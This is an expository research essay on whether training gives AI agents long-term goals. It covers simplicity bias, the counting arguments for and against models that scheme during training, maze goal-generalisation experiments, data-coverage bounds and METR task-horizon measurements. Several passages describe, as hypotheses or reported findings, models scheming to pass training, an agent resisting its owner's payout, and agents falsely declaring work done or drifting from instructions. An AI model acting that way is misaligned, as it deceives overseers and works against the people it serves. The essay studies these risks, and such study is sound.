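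The preference for simple functions exists before training starts. A network with random weights is far more likely to compute a particular simple function than a particular complex one. Mingard and colleagues measured a function's complexity K by how far a compression method could shorten the list of its 128 outputs. The chance of getting a particular function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, but the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so the network was about equally likely to start at any level of complexity. When they weakened the preference by spreading the initial weights more widely, the networks did much worse on simple targets.

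*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to favour simpler solutions when more complex ones fit the data equally well. Larger networks often show it too. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, typically learn patterns that combine a few inputs before patterns that combine many, according to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025).

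Many researchers have credited the bias to the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights in small steps. Mingard and colleagues found that the optimiser's odds of reaching a given solution are roughly those already set by the network's design. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, point to one component of the design, a calculation called ReLU that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They searched for better replacements on more than 20 datasets. For classifying images, they found almost the same function. For data in tables, replacements that favoured more complex solutions did better. Where images offered several usable cues, different replacements could lead the network to rely on different cues. At least in small networks, developers can therefore change what a network tends to learn without changing the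 data.

### More data can change the preferred solution

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of compression. To record the correct answers to N training examples in as few bits as possible, one can write down a model and then whatever corrections its predictions still need. The best model p is the one with the lowest value of

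L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the length of the model's description and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost.

Suppose a network has to tell water birds from land birds in photographs, and water birds usually appear in front of water. It could rely on the background, on the bird itself, or on the bird plus clues about where the picture was taken. Suppose also that these three models take 100, 1,000 and 10,000 bits to describe, and that encoding the correct labels with them takes a further 0.5, 0.1 and 0 bits per photograph. The background model then gives the shortest total description up to 2,250 photographs, the bird model from there to 90,000, and the model that also uses location clues above that. More data would therefore first lead the network to stop relying on the background, and later to use local clues that may fail in a new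 place. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured and watermarked images of handwritten digits moved through solutions in the order the researchers' theory predicted.

Their theory is about classification, but the formula suggests why more training of the same kind might never determine a goal's time horizon. A business agent whose goal is profit over 30 days and one whose goal is profit with no time limit may act identically in every training episode. D(p) is then the same for both, however large N becomes, and they differ only in L(p).

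### What counts as simple

L(p) depends on the learner, because a description can be short in one system and long in another. Carlsmith distinguishes two measures. The first is the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a programming language such as Python. This length depends on the language, much as the simplicity of "green" and "grue" did for Goodman. The second is the number of the network's parameters that the algorithm takes up. Carlsmith often prefers this measure because training actually has to allocate those parameters.

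A simpler goal may save a model very few parameters. A capable model already has concepts such as honesty, reward and profit, because it needs them to understand the world. It might need only something like a pointer to one of these concepts to pursue it as a goal. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, so that a 50-bit label could pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, a simpler pointer would save about 50 parameters at most, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He doesn't put much weight on the details of this picture.

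He also doubts that training would choose a goal for its simplicity alone. A model trained to collect gold coins seems more likely to end up wanting gold things than hydrogen, even if hydrogen were the simplest goal. One explanation of why simplicity bias works is that real patterns tend to be simple, so the bias helps a model form true beliefs, but there is no true goal for it to find in the same way.

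### Does a goal need a time limit?

An agent that wants profit needs a concept of profit, but one that wants profit until day 30 also needs a way to track the date and some connection between the two. This is the basic argument for expecting goals without a cut-off. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. "Solve the problem" is a natural goal for it to learn, and that goal doesn't expire when the five minutes are up. Training would penalise the goal only if it reduced reward, for example if the model spent its five minutes writing to urge people to solve the problem within the next century.

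A model may also measure time in actions rather than days or minutes. In training, the business agent might learn that it has 3,000 actions, enough for 30 simulated days. If the real firm needs only three actions a day, 3,000 actions will last more than two and a half years. Carlsmith thinks such mismatches make goals that outlast the episode somewhat more likely, because a goal that stays within the episode has to end at a particular point in calendar time.

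But a goal can be short-term without specifying a time limit. A model's goal might be to give an honest answer, regardless of what the answer leads to. Similarly, the business agent's goal might be for each decision to look like good management, which gives it no reason to plan for the tenth year.

The simplicity argument also compares only having a time limit with having none. Simplicity doesn't favour a ten-year limit over a 30-day one, just as Carlsmith doubts that "five minutes" is a simpler concept than "a month". If simplicity favours anything, it favours pursuing profit for ever, and an agent with that goal might resist paying out the firm's savings to its owner in year ten.

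A goal's time limit might also disappear after the goal has formed. Carlsmith describes a model that starts with a mix of habits and impulses about gold coins, later reflects on them, and concludes that it really wants as many coins as possible over all time. He doubts that this is typical. Many people who reflect on their values still choose short-term goals, and he worries that researchers who care about the very long run expect AI systems to reason as they do.

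### Counting possible goals

Some researchers argue from the number of possible goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: if a space holds many more Xs than Ys, we should expect to draw an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In the version that Carlsmith examines, a model can scheme in pursuit of almost any long-term goal, from paperclips to happiness, and all these goals lead it to behave well in training. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a much more specific goal. On this argument, training will probably produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward.

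Carlsmith does not accept that inference as it stands. If Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, he may still eat Mexican food because he likes it better. Training can also overcome enormous ratios. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, and each step of training halved the number of goals still possible, 100 steps would be enough to cancel the advantage. Carlsmith keeps a looser version of the argument, which he admits is unprincipled. He thinks that because there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

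Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions. They point out that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks cannot learn addition. Their example has 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that fit all 992 training problems has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those functions get nearly everything else wrong. Yet networks trained on those problems do generalise to new ones. Other researchers showed that bad solutions are also available by deliberately producing networks with near-perfect training accuracy that did no better than chance on new data. These networks usually lay close to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

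Belrose and Pope think it is a mistake to give every possibility the same probability, because the answer then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would make anything a fifty-fifty bet. They also doubt that training will produce networks with a separate part for a goal. They see a goal as a way of summarising behaviour, so they think counting possible goals is the wrong approach. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

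Evan Hubinger replied that one should count settings of the weights rather than functions. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no settings determine what a network does. A simple solution that depends on 5 of them leaves 15 free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations produce it. A complex solution that depends on 15 leaves 5 free, so only 32 combinations produce it. A random combination is therefore 1,024 times as likely to produce the simple solution as any one complex solution, so this kind of count predicts that networks will learn addition. The count still favours complex solutions as a class if there are more than 1,024 of them.

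Steven Byrnes, commenting later on the essay, called counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin. Another commenter asked what counting adds once simplicity sets the weights. The 1,024 rivals show that it adds something, but only for someone who knows the weights, and nobody in the exchange had measured them for the goals of a large model.

The addition example is limited because the networks succeeded on new problems much like the old ones, and in situations like that a 30-day goal and an unlimited goal lead to the same behaviour. Belrose and Pope leave open which learned patterns become more influential in unfamiliar situations and how those patterns affect an agent's long-term behaviour.

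### What agents learned to want in a maze

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object in small mazes, then tested what else the agents would pursue in unfamiliar situations. Each maze was an eight-by-eight grid, which the agent saw as a picture. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 for every other step. An episode lasted at most 200 steps.

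The goal object kept the same colour and shape throughout a stage of training. Three colours and four shapes made 12 possible goals, and the researchers trained one agent on each for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on a different red or black goal. The first analysis therefore covered 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

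In the tests, the maze contained two objects, a choice these agents had never faced. A new colour and two new shapes brought the number of objects to 24, which gave 276 possible pairs, each a separate test environment. Brown and Young ran each agent 100 times on every pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

Nothing in training had constrained these choices, so the agents could have behaved erratically. To check, the researchers gave each object a score V for each agent, using the Elo system from chess. The agent should choose object A over object B with probability

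1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means choosing A about 64% of the time. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. Leaving out near-ties, they were right 89.73% of the time. (That average covers a larger set of nearly 300 agents, which includes the 108.) The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent with one another, although this doesn't yet show that anyone could have foreseen them from the training.

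Shape generally influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did, and the cross had the most influence of any feature. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence.

Early goals persisted in an agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. It still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds, even though neither brought any reward in the second stage.

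Early goals could also block later ones. When an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, and it came to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Some agents' rewards didn't fall when the goal changed, because the agents were already pursuing a feature of the new object. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature, but it made little difference when they shared none.

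### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its sequence of goals alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten features, with a 1 for each colour or shape it has and a 0 for the rest.
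2. Give the object the value v = φ · Sw. Here w is the list of ten changeable numbers, and S is a table that sets how readily the agent learns each feature and how far learning one affects another.
3. Turn the value into a probability of going for the object instead of nothing, p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).
4. Simulate a training stage by changing w in 100 small steps, each of which raises J = p + τh(p). The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second, where h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p), keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable.
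5. Start the next stage from the w that the last one produced.
6. Compare the predicted choices with the real ones, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error.

The last step fits 57 numbers in total, and the same 57 serve for every agent.

If the simulation runs until w stops changing, each stage raises the goal object's value to 1/τ. A simplified calculation shows how this reproduces the findings. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, every value starts at 0, and training stops when the goal object's value reaches 1.4.

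| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent already values the red cross at 0.7 because it is red. The second stage only has to add another 0.7, which it divides between red and cross. The cross therefore ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. The diamond keeps its full value because nothing in the second stage reduces it.

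For a harder test, Brown and Young trained 190 more agents, in mazes that also contained an irrelevant object, or distractor, which made 298 agents in all. They scored the predictions with a measure of error (the KL divergence) that is zero for a perfect forecast:

| Method | Training sequences held back from fitting | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
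|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same method, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same method, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The method's error was less than half that of blind guessing, even for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. Using only the last training stage gave clearly worse predictions, so the agents' earlier training mattered. Ignoring the order of the stages raised the error much less, which suggests that order explains only a small part of the differences between agents, or that the method doesn't capture its effects well. The method also picked the preferred object 87.71% of the time, but that figure is for the agents used to fit it, so it doesn't show how well the method works on new training sequences.

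### From mazes to language models

Developers also train language models in stages, and Brown and Young hope to explain how those stages shape a model's values. The maze results show that an agent's preferences outside training can be orderly, and that its final training objective may not predict them well. But the researchers used one small image-processing network, one training algorithm, at most two stages and a single run for each sequence of stages. The preference for shape over colour is a known tendency of that kind of network, and there is no reason to expect it in a language model.

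A language model begins reinforcement learning with many concepts learned from text, so nobody can list its relevant features as a few colours and shapes. It can also follow instructions and reason about its own training. Fine-tuning it on a narrow task sometimes changes its behaviour well beyond that task, which would be hard to express as a sum of separate feature values.

The experiment never varied the horizon, which is its biggest gap as evidence about long-term goals. The agents chose between objects in episodes with the same maximum length as in training, so the results don't show whether an agent trained to look 30 days ahead would look ten years ahead, or whether early training on short tasks would leave a lasting preference for quick results. A similar experiment could test both by varying how long the agents wait for rewards.

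### A regular extension of the wrong thing

Premise 4 of the argument was that the system's pursuit of its training objective extends to a longer span in a regular way. The maze agents show that behaviour can extend regularly without extending the objective. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent's latest objective is to reach red crosses, but its attraction to red carries over most strongly. Someone could predict that from the agent's history and the network's biases, but probably not from the latest objective alone.

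Suppose the business agent's developers first train it to keep customers happy and then to make a profit, in simulated firms where happy customers usually bring profit. If it learns as the maze agents did, the second stage may mostly strengthen its concern for customers and add little concern for profit. In its second year, the firm might need to drop a product that customers love but that loses money on every sale. The agent would keep selling it, and its developers could have predicted this from the order of its training.

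## How much data a longer horizon requires

The business agent's developers could train it on data from second years instead of guessing about its second year. How many second years they would need depends mainly on how much of what happens in one is already in their data.

### Coverage

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this overlap *coverage*. Let d_train(s, a) be the share of training episodes in which, on a given day, the agent is in situation s and takes action a. Let d_dep(s, a) be the same share in deployment. Coverage is the smallest number C for which

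d_dep(s, a) ≤ C × d_train(s, a) for every s and a.

A small C is good. If C is 10, no combination of situation and action is more than ten times as common in deployment as it was in training. Suppose the agent's profit forecasts are wrong for 0.5% of the training data. They can then be wrong for at most 5% of cases in deployment, because each kind of case that it gets wrong becomes at most ten times as common. With C = 200 the same reasoning gives a limit of 100%, which is no help. If deployment includes anything that never occurred in training, no finite C will do. (Coverage limits the average error, whereas the two-thirds threshold in the medical example concerned what an observer could rule out for certain.)

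C can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the agent sets a high or a low price each day, and its developers have records of firms that chose by tossing a coin. In deployment, the agent follows one fixed plan of highs and lows. If customers remember every past price, the agent's situation includes the whole price history. After H days, the history produced by the plan appears in an average of one record out of 2ᴴ, but it always occurs in deployment, so C is at least 2ᴴ, which is 1,024 after ten days and more than a billion after thirty. C grows more slowly if the records resemble the plan, but the growth is still exponential. If the firms in the records made the plan's choice 90% of the time, C would be about 24 after 30 days and about 5 × 10¹⁶ after a year.

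The growth comes from the assumption that the whole past matters. If customers respond only to today's price, the only other thing that matters may be how much cash the firm has. With 100 possible levels of cash, there are then only 200 combinations of situation and action. As long as each combination makes up at least a thousandth of the data, C can't exceed 1,000, however long the firm runs.

Getting such data can be hard. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied a learner that has to decide how to collect its data before seeing any results, in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. With S situations, A actions and episodes of H steps, the learner needs on the order of A^min(S−1, H) episodes in the worst case. For two actions, 31 situations and episodes of 30 steps or more, that is on the order of 2³⁰ episodes. In the hard cases, the situations form a chain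 and one wrong action sends the agent back to the start, so an agent choosing at random almost never reaches the end.

### What theory guarantees

The best-known guarantee for a change of setting comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to a rule that makes yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a customer will repay a debt:

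error in deployment ≤ error in training + D + λ.

Here "error in training" means the error over the whole training distribution, not just the sample. D measures how much the training and deployment distributions differ for the kind of rule in use. It is the largest difference, across all pairs of rules the method could have learned, between how often the two rules disagree in training and how often they disagree in deployment. λ is the lowest sum of training and deployment error that any single rule of that kind achieves. With a training error of 2%, D = 0.15 and λ = 0.01, the rule will be wrong at most 18% of the time in deployment.

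Someone can estimate D from the new customers' details without knowing who repays, but estimating λ requires repayment results from the new setting. A large λ can make the guarantee useless even when D is 0. Suppose customers who all repaid their first loans apply again during a recession, and all default. D would be 0 because the customers look the same, and λ would be 1 because any prediction that was right about a customer before is now wrong. The business agent's developers won't have even the details of its second-year customers until the second year.

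Ben-David and colleagues treat each prediction separately, but an agent's mistake can change the situations it faces later. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the effect of this for an agent that learns to copy an expert from records. Suppose that the agent departs from the expert's choice with probability ε per step, measured in situations the expert reaches, and that the loss at each step is at most 1. Over T steps, the agent's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

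The square appears because a single mistake can spoil all the remaining steps. Suppose the business agent copies a good manager and has a 0.1% chance per day of making its first mistake. The mistake takes the firm somewhere the records don't reach, and the firm loses a day's profit on every day that follows. The expected loss is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2,

or about half a day's profit over 30 days and 67 days' profit over a year. The year is about 12 times as long as the month, and the loss is about 144 times as large.

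Later methods avoid this quadratic growth. In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed letting the agent act, asking the expert what to do in the situations the agent reached, and training the agent on the answers. The loss then grows with T rather than T², and is proportional to the cost of recovering from one mistake. If recovery costs three days' profit, a year of the business agent's errors costs about 1.1 days' profit. The method needs an expert who can give advice about firms that an AI has mismanaged.

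Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain copying can do much better than T² suggests. If the expert applies one fixed rule every day, a longer record contains more examples of that rule, so the error per day falls as the records get longer. With n records of T days, ε shrinks roughly as 1/(nT), and T²ε becomes T/n. If an episode's total reward also stays within a fixed range, the number of records needed doesn't grow with the horizon. The analysis assumes that the expert's choices involve no chance and that the learner can represent the expert's rule. Each record must still span the whole horizon, so 1,000 year-long records cover 1,000 years of business, compared with 82 years for 1,000 month-long ones.

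Copying at best reproduces the expert. To find out whether a different way of running a firm would do better, developers have to work it out from records of what people did, and the bounds on how much data this takes are much worse. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes that the value of every policy is a weighted sum of known features, such as cash and stock, and that the data vary well along all these features. Even with these favorable assumptions, the number of examples any method needs to estimate one policy's value usefully grows exponentially with the horizon in the worst case. Estimates for early steps depend on estimates for later ones, so small errors can multiply as they carry back from later steps to earlier ones.

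Such lower bounds show that some problems are this hard. Running a shop may be easier, but developers need a specific reason to expect that, such as data close to the policy in question, the ability to experiment, or a known structure in the problem.

### The supply of year-long examples

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model after its attempts produce results, so longer attempts slow training. A thousand rounds of adjustment take 83 days if each attempt lasts two hours, 82 years if it lasts 30 days and 1,000 years if it lasts a year. Running 10,000 firms at once would provide more data for each adjustment, but the developers would still have to wait a year between adjustments.

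A simulator removes the wait for long-term consequences, as in Andon Labs' simulated year of running vending machines, but the agent can learn only from the consequences the programmers included. If they did not model suppliers remembering late payments, simulating more years would not teach the agent about it.

Using Christiano's 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans would also remove the wait. He expected a model trained to predict one day ahead to do badly at first when predicting 10 or 100 days ahead, but thought a moderate amount of further training could improve it greatly. Developers could train models to predict slow results and use the predictions as feedback. He thought learning to make these predictions would often be much easier than learning the skilled behaviour itself.

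Ten thousand examples are enough to answer some questions. If half the plans included opening a second shop and half didn't, developers could estimate the difference in success rates to within about two percentage points. But ten yes-or-no choices can combine in 1,024 ways, which leaves about ten plans for each combination. Twenty choices can combine in about a million ways, most of which nobody tried. The examples also aren't independent. If they all come from the same 20 years, the 10,000 firms went through the same few recessions.

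Past records lack the results of actions nobody took, and this is their most important gap. A record shows that a firm borrowed and grew, but not how the same firm would have done without the loan. Firms that didn't borrow are a poor comparison because lenders pick their borrowers, much as the simulator gave its loans to firms with loyal customers. Firms that failed early may also have left few documents. An AI manager can also do things that no manager in the records could, such as negotiating with 500 suppliers in an afternoon, and for these actions d_train is zero.

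### Building long journeys out of short ones

In some problems, structure can make up for missing data. Someone who can walk from any street corner to the next can cross a city without having practised the whole route. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) examines when a trained agent can do this. Each agent's input includes a goal, which is a state to reach. An agent shows *horizon generalisation* if, after training, it reaches distant goals as well as nearby ones.

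They connect this to a property they call *planning invariance*. Let s be the current state, g the goal and w a waypoint on the best route from s to g. A policy π is invariant to planning if

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w),

meaning that it acts the same way whether its instructions name the final goal or the waypoint. Breaking the journey into stages would then give it no advantage.

The proof works by repeatedly doubling the distance over which the agent acts perfectly. Suppose it acts perfectly whenever the goal is less than 30 steps away. A goal nearly 60 steps away has a waypoint about halfway, less than 30 steps from the agent. The agent already takes the right action for that waypoint, and by planning invariance it takes the same action for the distant goal. The same argument applies after each step, so the agent handles every distance up to 60, then 120, 240 and so on.

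An agent can get planning invariance from a learned measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

In words, going through w is never shorter than the shortest route. The distance may depend on direction. For example, opening a shop can take months, but closing it can take a day. Some networks guarantee the inequality by design.

Real agents succeed less often each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues use η (eta) for the share of the success rate that remains after each doubling. In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.8 for a method designed around the triangle inequality and about 0.5 for some methods with a simpler measure of distance. In a harder test, the researchers trained simulated four-legged robots on goals at most 10 metres away and tested them on more distant goals. Some methods succeeded at distances beyond those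 used in training, but none generalised perfectly, and both the learning method and the network's design affected how well the robots did.

As a rough illustration of η, suppose the business agent always succeeds at 30-day goals and η stays constant. Ten years is about seven doublings of 30 days, so the agent would reach ten-year goals about 21% of the time with η = 0.8 and less than 1% of the time with η = 0.5.

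Even this optimistic calculation depends on two assumptions that may not hold for the business agent. The first is that the agent has mastered nearby goals from *every* state it could pass through. The theorem covers new combinations of familiar starting points and goals, but not unfamiliar states. An agent trained only on new firms has never practised running an eight-year-old one. The developers could reduce this problem by starting some 30-day episodes with simulated eight-year-old firms, provided they know what such firms look like.

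The second assumption is that the task is to reach a state. The best route to a distant place is made up of the best routes between the places along it, so short journeys are parts of long ones. Maximising profit may not work that way. The best ten-year plan may include a month of heavy losses while the firm refits its shop, and an agent that had learned to maximise 30-day profit would never accept those losses. Myers and colleagues note that invariance to planning for an arbitrary reward does not guarantee horizon generalisation, even for an agent that is optimal over short horizons.

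### When distant goals make an agent worse

Training directly on distant goals also has a drawback, since it can make agents worse at reaching nearby ones, as Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) found in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*. Their agents learned from fixed recordings by a common method, in which the training program picks a moment in a recording and treats a later state as the goal the agent had been pursuing. The researchers varied how much later that state was.

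When an agent fails at a distant goal, researchers normally can't tell whether the goal was hard or the training went badly. Zhou and colleagues separated the two by testing every agent with a perfect planner that always broke the task into the same nearby goals. The tasks involved moving up to four cubes and manipulating other objects. Agents trained by imitation did much worse when their training goals were more distant, even though the test goals stayed equally close. Reinforcement learning reduced this decline by an amount that depended on the method. Distance alone didn't fully explain the results, since agents could still do well if their training mixed distant goals with many near ones.

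This happens because a distant goal gives little information about what to do now. Suppose a robot has to put three cubes in place, and all six possible orders are equally common in the recordings. If the goal is the state after the first move, the robot can tell which cube to pick up, but if the goal is the state with all three cubes in place, each cube is equally likely to be the right one to start with. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the information a later state carries about the present action can never increase with the delay. An agent trained on distant goals learns to rely on its current situation and less on the goal, even when the goal is close.

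Training a second agent only on nearby goals and using it as a teacher reduced the problem. The main agent learned to copy both the teacher's actions and how strongly those actions responded to changes in the situation. Success rose from 4% to 30% on the three-cube tasks, but only from 0% to 3% on the four-cube tasks.

The finding is a reason for caution about Christiano's 10,000 plans. Many different first weeks could lead to the same position after a year, so a firm's position at that point gives little information about what it should do in its first week. Long records would be more useful if they included intermediate results, such as monthly accounts.

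### Longer problems for language models

A version of this question arises for transformers in *length generalisation*, which means solving longer problems than those in training. Addition is the usual test because the same procedure works for numbers of any size. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), McLeish, Bansal and colleagues trained networks on numbers of up to 20 digits. They labelled each digit with its place in the number, and their best networks added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. Without help of this kind, networks often fail to match digits that have the same place value.

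In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), Yongchao Zhou and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a standard transformer to add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in its training. The results varied widely with the random starting weights and the order of the training data, so two networks that had done equally well on short sums could differ greatly on long ones.

Lee, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a network on progressively longer problems. At each stage, the network solved problems slightly longer than those it had trained on, and the researchers removed the answers that were probably wrong and trained it on the rest. Repeating this took it from 10-digit to 100-digit addition. The method requires telling good answers from bad ones at each new length, which is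 much harder when the answers are plans for the next year.

### How long a task current systems can finish

METR measures a model's skill at long tasks by its *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the measure, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

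METR staff published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working year is about 50 times as long, or between five and six doublings, so models would reach year-long tasks in about 20 months if the trend continued.

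Some of these numbers are uncertain, such as the horizon for Opus 4.6, which had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. This is partly because few long tasks have known lengths. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had to estimate the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

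Tenfold increases in task length are not all equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Earlier tenfold increases are therefore a poor guide to how hard the next will be, which weakens Christiano's argument that a model that has progressed through six powers of ten in task length, from a second to a month, should manage one more.

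METR points out that a time horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an AI agent works independently, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Much of a shop's year consists of separate small jobs. It resembles a long task only where decisions depend on remembering earlier events, such as a decision in March that depends on what happened in January.

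Models do worse on everyday work than on these tests. OpenAI published figures for tasks that its own researchers hand to agents in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026):

| Time the task would take a person | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over this period, so part of the gain may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

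Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at an 80% success rate, the horizon implied by benchmarks is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data. Much of the gap may come from differences in the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and running a business rarely involves any of these. A week-long horizon on such tasks is good evidence that a model can keep a complicated project going for some time, but weak evidence of how it would run a firm for a week.

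### Independent errors and real ones

A simple calculation makes progress on long tasks look harder than it has been. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can't repair them. If the agent notices and fixes nine errors out of ten, only one step in 10,000 does lasting damage, and the chance of success rises to about 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Some of the repair happens in the *harness*, the software around the model that runs tools, stores notes and retries failed steps. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report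 that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness.

Errors aren't independent either. METR runs each model six times on every task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been a coin toss, only about 3% of the tasks would have had the same result in all six runs. Most of the uncertainty was about which tasks GPT-5 could do, so counting steps would have predicted its results badly.

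OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. If agents had the same chance of failing in every hour of work, doubling a task's length would square the success rate. A 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would then mean about 21% on the longer ones, but the agents succeeded on 35%. Researchers may have been more selective about which long tasks they delegated, which would also raise that rate.

Dependence can also make long tasks harder than the formula predicts. An agent that misreads a contract in its first week may base a month of decisions on that mistake, even if each decision is sensible given the last. Chen and colleagues describe agents that lose track of an earlier decision or declare a half-finished job done. Such mistakes can become more likely as the agent's history grows, so a success rate measured over short tasks may overstate how well the agent would perform in a firm's second year.

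### Long-term skill and long-term goals

Nearly all these measurements concern skill. Myers and colleagues told their agents which state to reach, and METR's tasks come with instructions. Success shows that an agent can carry out a long assigned task, but not what it would pursue over the same period if the instructions ended or if some other result scored better.

Skills and goals can also require very different amounts of data. Learning to run an eight-year-old firm may take thousands of examples, because so many things can happen in one. Telling two goals apart takes only a situation in which they lead to different actions, such as a repair that pays for itself on day 100. Christiano thought that a model that already understood the world might therefore need very little long-term data to settle on a motivation. Ngo doubted that developers would do enough long-term training to change a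 model's motivations much. Neither their exchange nor the experiments on distance and length provide measurements of this.

Year-long episodes would take developers far more time than 30-day episodes. The longer episodes would rule out some goals, such as making the bank balance peak on day 30, but not goals that differ only after the first year.

The cube experiments come closest to connecting horizon with goals. Agents trained on distant goals responded less to the goal they were given and relied more on their current situation. If training on year-long records had the same effect on a business agent, the agent might do what firms in its position usually did, even after its owner asked for something else. Nobody has shown this in a language model that runs a business. An owner who saw such behavior might well conclude that the agent had long-term plans of its own, when the real cause was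 that its instructions had too little effect on what it did.

Chen and colleagues also list agents that drift from the goal they were given. A drifting agent may have forgotten its instructions, or it may have been pursuing something else all along. A developer can begin to tell which by repeating the original instructions in the agent's sixth month. If the agent returns to its task, the problem is probably memory. If it can state the instructions accurately and still doesn't follow them, giving it more storage for notes won't help.

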